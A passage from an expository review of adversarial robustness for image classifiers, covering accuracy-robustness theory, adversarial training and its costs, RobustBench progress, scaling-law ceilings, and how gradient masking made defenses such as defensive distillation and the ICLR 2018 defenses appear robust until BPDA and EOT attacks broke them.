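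They prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the best boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the first bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. For CIFAR-10 images, the same change in ε would reduce an earlier bound, proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), by less than 0.2%. The new result applies to two-class problems and shows what is possible when the classifier can have any shape, not what a particular network can do.

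Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier trade-offs for simple families of classifiers. Nakkiran had proposed that robust training reduces accuracy because the classifiers are too simple. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, so a richer family would not remove that trade-off. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The theorem is still compatible with their bound, because the constants in the bound depend on the data and the theorem uses an ε large enough to reverse the weak features. The alternating strips of Zhang and colleagues are also compatible with the bound, because the bound is for fixed data and the strips get narrower as ε shrinks.

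A small shift in the boundary reduces accuracy only a little if, and only if, few images lie near the boundary, so geometric accuracy is not the percentage of images labeled correctly. In the smooth case, the constant also grows in proportion to d. With finite training data, the proof requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For ε = 0.1 and only 15 dimensions, that is more than 10²² examples, ignoring constants. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for datasets of realistic size.

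### Which assumptions fit photographs

Morris and colleagues assume that examples can occur everywhere and that the probability of each label changes gradually across the boundary. Yang and colleagues assume an empty gap between the classes. These assumptions cannot both hold for the same data. A gap seems to describe clear photographs better, because an image halfway between a truck and a frog is usually a blend that no camera would record. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) supports this view with examples on a sphere, where a quite robust classifier exists when both classes are concentrated in small regions.

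A simpler argument does not use distances. If no permitted change alters what an image shows, and every image has one correct label, then the correct labelling is itself a classifier with 100% clean and robust accuracy. People come close to this on clear photographs, since they rarely misname an object even under perturbations of ε = 16/255.

This argument fails for images that don't determine their label. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are so blurred at 32 by 32 pixels that a person can't tell a cat from a dog, although the person who labelled the original may have known. A classifier can gain accuracy on such images by using non-robust features, as in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. Robustness therefore plausibly requires some loss of accuracy on ambiguous images, and the size of the loss depends on how many of them a dataset contains. For clear photographs and the usual limits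 on perturbation size, none of these theorems shows that robustness must reduce accuracy. The results on limited data give a more plausible explanation for the accuracy that current networks lose.

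## Adversarial training, its gains and its price

The 2013 attack was too slow for extensive experiments with adversarial training, but faster gradient attacks made such experiments practical. Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as a single optimization problem.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause:

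min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, since it asks for the most damaging δ against the current weights. The outer minimum is the defender's problem. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation could fool the network, whichever attack produced it. The training program approximates the inner maximum with PGD:

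1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within ε to each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD to raise the loss on each image.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
5. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations against the updated network.

Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ maximizes it exactly. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on evidence from training, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

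The attack used in training has to be strong. A network trained with FGSM at a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that classified MNIST accurately with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a ResNet widened tenfold. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was about 86% on images with perturbations made for an ordinarily trained copy of the network, and 64.2% when the perturbations were made for a second adversarially trained copy. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy much less, from 99.2% to 98.8%.

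### What the inner attack costs

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each PGD step also needs one of each. Adversarial training with k PGD steps per weight update therefore takes k + 1 pairs of passes for each batch instead of one. Seven PGD steps require about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten require about eleven times as much.

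Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a more detailed count of the compute required. A normal backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. PGD needs only the gradient with respect to the image, not the weights, which halves the compute for its backward passes. An ordinary training step therefore takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, and one with k PGD steps takes 2k + 3. Ten PGD steps bring the total to 23, about 7.7 times the ordinary amount. With the TRADES loss, which also needs the network's output on the unaltered images, Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at 27 forward passes, nine times the ordinary amount.

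Some methods avoid much of this computation. *You Only Propagate Once*, a 2019 method designed for fast adversarial training, has 87.20% clean and 44.83% robust accuracy in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10. The entry for Mądry and colleagues, with the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. But the most robust entries have used far more computation.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, it is common to train for as long as possible, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training program first reduced the size of its weight updates. By the end it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the loss on altered training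 images was still falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
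| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The best values are slightly too favorable because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. A fair procedure would use a separate set of images for that choice.

The finding changed how researchers should read earlier progress. Most of the apparently large improvement of TRADES over plain PGD training came from stopping early. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under PGD, but they used a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training reached 56.8% when stopped at its best point.

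Neither larger networks nor smoother reductions in the size of the weight updates prevented robust overfitting. Penalties on large weights and standard ways of varying the training images helped to differing degrees, but none of these did better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a more robust network than early stopping did, although the results varied a lot from one pass through the training data to the next. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robustness takes more data to learn than accuracy.

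### Protection against one norm

The inner maximum covers only the perturbations that the training rule allows, so the objective doesn't reward robustness to any others. Two classifiers can have opposite weaknesses. Suppose one colour value is 0.3 in every cat picture and 0.7 in every dog picture, and the average of all 3,072 values is 0.48 for cats and 0.52 for dogs. Classifier A uses the single value and classifier B uses the average, both with a threshold of 0.5.

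| Classifier | Change needed to fool it | L-infinity attack, ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One value by 0.2 | Fails | Succeeds |
| B | Every value by 0.02, an L2 size of 1.11 | Succeeds | Fails |

Training against L-infinity attacks favours A, and training against L2 attacks favours B.

Training against one norm can give some protection against another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their L-infinity-trained MNIST network with L2 perturbations and found that its accuracy stayed fairly high up to a size of 4.5, which is large enough to confuse people. But they used only PGD, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Within the L-infinity norm, the network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

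A defender can train against several norms at once by including perturbations from each in the inner maximum. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) gives results for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on 10,000 unaltered test images. The network trained for L1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes, labels 8,706 correctly, while the one trained for L1, L2 and L-infinity together labels 8,174 correctly. The training methods differ in other ways too, so the extra norms may not account for the whole five-point difference.

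### Progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests all its entries with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack. Its table shows how far robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 has risen:

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Additional unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
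| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million better generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Larger network and more generated images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised robust accuracy by nine. The entry for Rice and colleagues, who used early stopping, lists 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy, though with a wider network.

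After TRADES, clean and robust accuracy mostly rose together, mainly because of more data, though larger networks also helped. The table lists one 2020 method with and without additional images, using the same architecture and network size. The additional images raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Generated images can replace additional photographs. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step, can produce as many new CIFAR-10-style images as the training needs. Their quality matters as well as their number. With the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, a 2021 method that used 100 million generated images reached 63.38% robust accuracy, and a 2023 method that used 20 million from a better generator reached 67.31%.

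Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of generated images on a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Training only on the original CIFAR-10 images gave 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, accuracy rose to 94.40% and 73.77%, respectively. A constant supply of fresh images makes it harder for the network to overfit to a small set, even though a generator that has learned from the same photographs adds no new photographs.

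Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight in TRADES on keeping answers stable under attack. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without making it more robust. Its robust accuracy was 71.22% at β = 2, peaked slightly higher in between, and was 70.69% at β = 6.

Bartoldson and colleagues made the 2024 advance by training a network of 366 million parameters on a total of 500 million images, using some of the generated ones more than once. They also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network of 267 million.

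The 2024 network still led RobustBench's table in the April 2026 copy. A modified version of it, MeanSparse, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a higher score than the 2024 network's for a vision transformer that is not in the table. In their own test it had 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, though another of their tables gives 74.94%. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of it.

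Progress on harder datasets has been slower. For CIFAR-100, the leading network in RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse version of the transformer Swin-L as the leader on ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255. It has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Since a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 score by two points, the ImageNet score may also be too high.

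### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation alone would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. A, B and E are constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones.

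The exponents are small, so the two terms fall slowly as N and D grow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with N × D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much.

For images that match real ones perfectly, the fitted value of E is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy under attack with a straight line fitted to their networks:

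accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.898

On this prediction, robust accuracy levels off just below 90%, however large the network and dataset. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling is much less certain than its decimal places suggest. It is extrapolated across almost nine orders of magnitude from networks of one type. A second formula in the same paper, which treats image quality differently, has E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. The first formula gives about 84% if image quality is set to that of one existing generator. A different architecture could also change the curve. The transformer of Wu and colleagues did slightly better than the best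 WideResNet, despite having fewer parameters and using a smaller, lower-quality set of generated images. The laws support the claim that simply enlarging WideResNets is a poor strategy more strongly than the claim that no method can exceed 90%.

### Images that no longer show their class

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 altered test images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the altered ones. Average human accuracy was 25 points lower on the altered images, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21 points.

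Assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, average human accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the image seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

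These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because their true label has arguably changed. So for about 7% of the test set, ε = 8/255 is too large to guarantee that an image keeps its true label. A robust network relies less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to alter the visible shapes. Studies cited by Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often.

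Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Most of the network's errors are therefore real failures, including errors on 1,902 images that people or GPT-4 could still recognise. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling weakly supports the scaling law. Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and the images were altered to fool the network, so people might do worse against an attack aimed at them.

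### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually give clean and robust accuracy but seldom say how accurate a similar network would be without the defense. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from the best ordinary classifier and from an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture:

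| Dataset and limit | Models | Average clean accuracy | Against the best classifier | Against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The paper's figure captions are less reliable than its tables. For example, one caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, although their average is 87.49%.

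Of the 184 models with a matched architecture, 94 have only an approximate match, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points instead of 3.5 to 17.5. The largest change is on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match, so part of that change may come from which models remain.

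The averages also include old and unusual models. One is a small CIFAR-10 network that was built so that its robustness can be proved, and it has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.9 points below the best classifier.

Even for a single network, the price depends on the baseline. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.68%:

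| Ordinary baseline for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 1.1 |
| The same architecture, published figure used by Bunzel | 96.0% | 2.3 |
| Median classifier on a public leaderboard | 98.90% | 5.2 |
| Best classifier on that leaderboard | 99.50% | 5.8 |

The first two rows describe the same architecture, but the difference between them is larger than the gap in the first row. Some robust classifiers have no gap relative to RobustBench's baseline. One of these, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues is even more accurate.

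None of these baselines isolates the effect of adversarial training. The 2024 network learned from hundreds of millions of generated images, and an ordinary network trained on the same images might be more accurate than 94.78%. The fairest comparison uses the same architecture and data for both ordinary and adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues did when they found a loss of eight points. Bunzel proposes testing ordinary and robust versions under the same protocol.

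For someone choosing a classifier, the best available alternative is the more relevant baseline. The 2024 network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, more than twelve times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Whether the added robustness justifies the extra errors depends on how often the classifier will face an attacker, and an attacker who stays within 8/255 can still make the robust network fail on 26% of images.

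## How masked gradients made weak defenses look strong

Adversarial training makes a network robust by changing how it classifies inputs near each image. A defense can also make an attack fail by removing the gradient the attack follows, without changing any of the network's classifications. Researchers call this gradient masking, and between 2015 and 2018 it made several published defenses look far more robust than they were.

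### A score without a slope

Suppose a linear classifier answers "dog" if its score is at least 0 and "cat" otherwise, and a cat picture has a score of −0.504. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, the worst perturbation within 8/255 raised the score by 0.96. FGSM finds that perturbation, which raises the score to 0.456, so the classifier answers "dog".

Now suppose the defender rounds the score down to a multiple of 0.01 before comparing it with 0. The cat's score becomes −0.51 and stays there if an attacker changes a pixel very slightly, so the gradient is zero. The same is true for almost every image. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it leaves the image unchanged. PGD adds its random starting noise and then makes no further changes. Under either attack, the measured accuracy is close to the clean accuracy.

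Rounding down never moves a score from one side of 0 to the other, so every possible image gets the same label as before. Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so it hasn't changed, and the old perturbation still changes this image's label from cat to dog. An attacker can compute that perturbation from the unrounded score or from a substitute model. The Boundary Attack also works because it uses only labels, and Brendel and colleagues point out that masking cannot stop it.

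*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantized networks, which round their internal numbers to a few levels. It warns of a false sense of security, because attacks made on a full-precision copy often work on the quantized network too.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method adds a temperature T to the softmax:

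pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting and with it the network's blind spots. Distillation mainly changed the size of the logits. The softmax divides them by 100 during training, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

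With T = 1, logits that large usually push the softmax probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become 300, 100 and 0, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores 0, and the gradient usually becomes 0 as well. But "cat" still has the highest logit, so the prediction does not change. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰, and gave this as the reason for the defense's success.

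In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the original attack. Its success rate on distilled MNIST networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. These results give no sign that distillation protects a network. They also don't show that it makes one weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

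Carlini and Wagner's later attack on the logits, built to test defensive distillation, succeeded on every image. For random targets, the average L2 distance was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.60 and 0.33. The distilled networks did need somewhat larger changes, but the difference was much smaller than one would expect from the original success rates. In the original tests, raising the temperature T from 1 to 100 had reduced the attack's success from 91% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner found a correlation of only −0.05 between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find.

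Adversarial examples that transfer from another model can also defeat defensive distillation. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM, which is true when FGSM is run directly on the distilled network. But when Papernot and colleagues ran it on a substitute network, the resulting adversarial examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. In that study of black-box attacks, they named gradient masking, which they defined as building a model without useful gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

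The same rounding can happen when nobody is trying to build a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for images of voting ballots and found that some had zero gradients after training, because they were so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The attack worked again with a modified loss.

### Ten detectors

Some defenses try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, while others looked for statistical differences between natural and altered images or checked whether the network's answer stayed the same after the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

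Several detectors had looked good only because the tests were weak. One caught 99% of the images made with FGSM and another simple attack. Against the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack, the best version researchers could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of natural images. Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always black in natural images and which typical attacks brighten slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference disappeared.

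An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search. Let D be the detector's score, positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the classifier's ten, with the logit

(D + 1) · (highest of the ten logits)

The combined network picks the eleventh class when the detector's output, D, is positive, and one of the original ten when D is negative. The attack then targeted one of those ten classes, so any image it found would fool both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector network on MNIST, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than on an unprotected classifier.

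The same method failed against a detector that runs each image through the network many times, with different units switched off at random, and flags it if the outputs vary too much. This detector still caught 60% of the attacks, so it would have seemed to work if testing had stopped there. It measures variation in the probabilities rather than the logits, which made the combined loss change too steeply for gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner then used a different loss. They fixed several versions of the network, each with different units off, and searched for an image that all of them gave the target label. This succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack needed an average L2 change of 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05, and about five times the usual change on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see the difference there.

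An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Nine defenses from one conference

By 2018, researchers commonly tested their defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD, and new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two with proofs of robustness and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine, including a detection measure that its inventors had not meant as a defense.

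Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each defense's paper.

| Defense | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
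| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Most rows use an L-infinity limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The limit was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN had L2 limits. The figures are for each defense alone, although some of the papers also combined their defenses with adversarial training.

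The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept roughly its reported accuracy. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier one, held in a weaker sense, because its inventors had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or points in a useless direction, usually because the defense includes a step that isn't differentiable, such as rounding the score. Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real step in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smooth function in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

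Many defenses clean up the image with some function g before passing it to the classifier f. Since g(x) should look much like x, the attacker can pretend in the backward pass that g does nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(x′), evaluated at x′ = g(x)

For the rounded score, this means using a slope of 1 instead of 0 for the rounding, which gives back the original gradient. The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors tend to average out. The forward pass still has to use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

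Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its inventors wanted to make networks less linear, and they reported 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under an attack they had designed for the encoding. BPDA, which replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp, reduced accuracy to 0%. When combined with adversarial training, the encoding had seemed to reach 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the training had used an attack that the encoding weakened.

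The input transformations used as defenses included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. The strongest had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests. An attack that used BPDA, and averaged gradients over the random transformations, made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label for every image.

One detector looked for adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread inside the network. Its inventors had tried to attack it and failed every time, because the nearest neighbours change as the image changes, so the gradient computed for the current neighbours is unreliable. Athalye and colleagues avoided that gradient by ignoring the detector and making adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.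 The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Random gradients and the 3D-printed turtle

Some defenses change the image or the network at random each time they classify. The gradient then differs from run to run, and a perturbation made for one random setting may fail under the next. The remedy came from a different problem. An adversarial example printed on paper often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore searched for an object that would fool a classifier on average over many views:

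maximize the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random change of angle, distance, lighting or camera noise, and λ controls how closely the result must resemble the original. At every step, the program draws new random views and averages their gradients. This method is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The group used it to design an altered surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle. An ImageNet classifier labelled the altered turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints and "turtle" in only 2. The same classifier recognised an unaltered print every time.

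Against a random defense, EOT samples the defender's own transformations instead of camera angles. One of the ICLR defenses resized each ImageNet picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331, which gives 12,528 possible results. Its inventors attacked a small, fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally labelled correctly, and they called an attack on many more computationally impossible. EOT doesn't have to go through them all, because it draws new ones at each step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a few. It cut accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

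Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy, but they had attacked a faulty implementation of the defense. Carlini (2020) acknowledged his mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The original attack does not work on the correct version, but a slightly modified attack that uses BPDA reduces accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense is still weak.

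### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean an image by running a neural network many times in a row. To compute a gradient through the whole process, the attacker has to multiply the effects of all the repetitions, which can make the gradient too small or too large to use. If each of 200 repetitions halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁶⁰, and if each increases it by half, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁵.

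One remedy is to rewrite the search so that the loop drops out. Defense-GAN has a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The defense replaces each incoming image with the closest picture that G can produce, then classifies that picture. An attacker can search over z instead of over pixels:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z))

Every candidate in the attacker's search is a picture that the generator G can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave it unchanged, and the attacker needs to compute the gradient of G only once per step. The search always succeeded, which shows that adversarial examples exist even among the generator's own pictures. The perturbations were 1.46 times as large as those for an undefended classifier.

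But the real Defense-GAN finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors often undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which fooled it 45% of the time. Part of its remaining robustness came from these errors. A later attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) added noise while searching for adversarial examples, so that they would work despite the errors, and it fooled Defense-GAN 97% of the time.

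PixelDefend moves each image towards a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and dismissed attacking the whole system as impractical, because gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems by skipping the cleaning step in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. Rewriting the search had revealed the flaw in Defense-GAN's principle, but BPDA was the method that weakened both of the actual defenses.

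### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should find a loss at least as high as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who knows everything about the model can also do anything that a black-box attacker can.
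3. Accuracy stays above 0% with no limit on ε. The attacker could then replace a cat picture with a dog picture, so failure means that the search isn't working.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Random changes are far less efficient than a useful gradient.
5. A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful. Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one.

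The rounded score shows at least two of these signs, because a transfer attack beats PGD and PGD still fails when ε is huge. The ICLR papers contained similar signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. On the strongest version of Defense-GAN, an attack with no limit on the perturbation caused errors on less than 5% of images.

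The third sign can appear without masked gradients if a classifier ignores its input, as the program that always answers "cat" does. The reasoning is sound for a classifier that labels most photographs correctly.

Researchers still use the list. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks a new defense against all five points and reports that it passes. *DRIFT* (2025) adds a direct check, comparing the slope predicted by the gradient with the actual change in loss over a short distance. On the rounded score, the gradient predicts no change, but the check shows one if the move is long enough to cross a rounding step. To test a defense that compresses images, *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the defense's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the original gradient had barely helped it.

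Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not appear in every case of masking. An attack can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen loss function. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defenses.

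## How Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses

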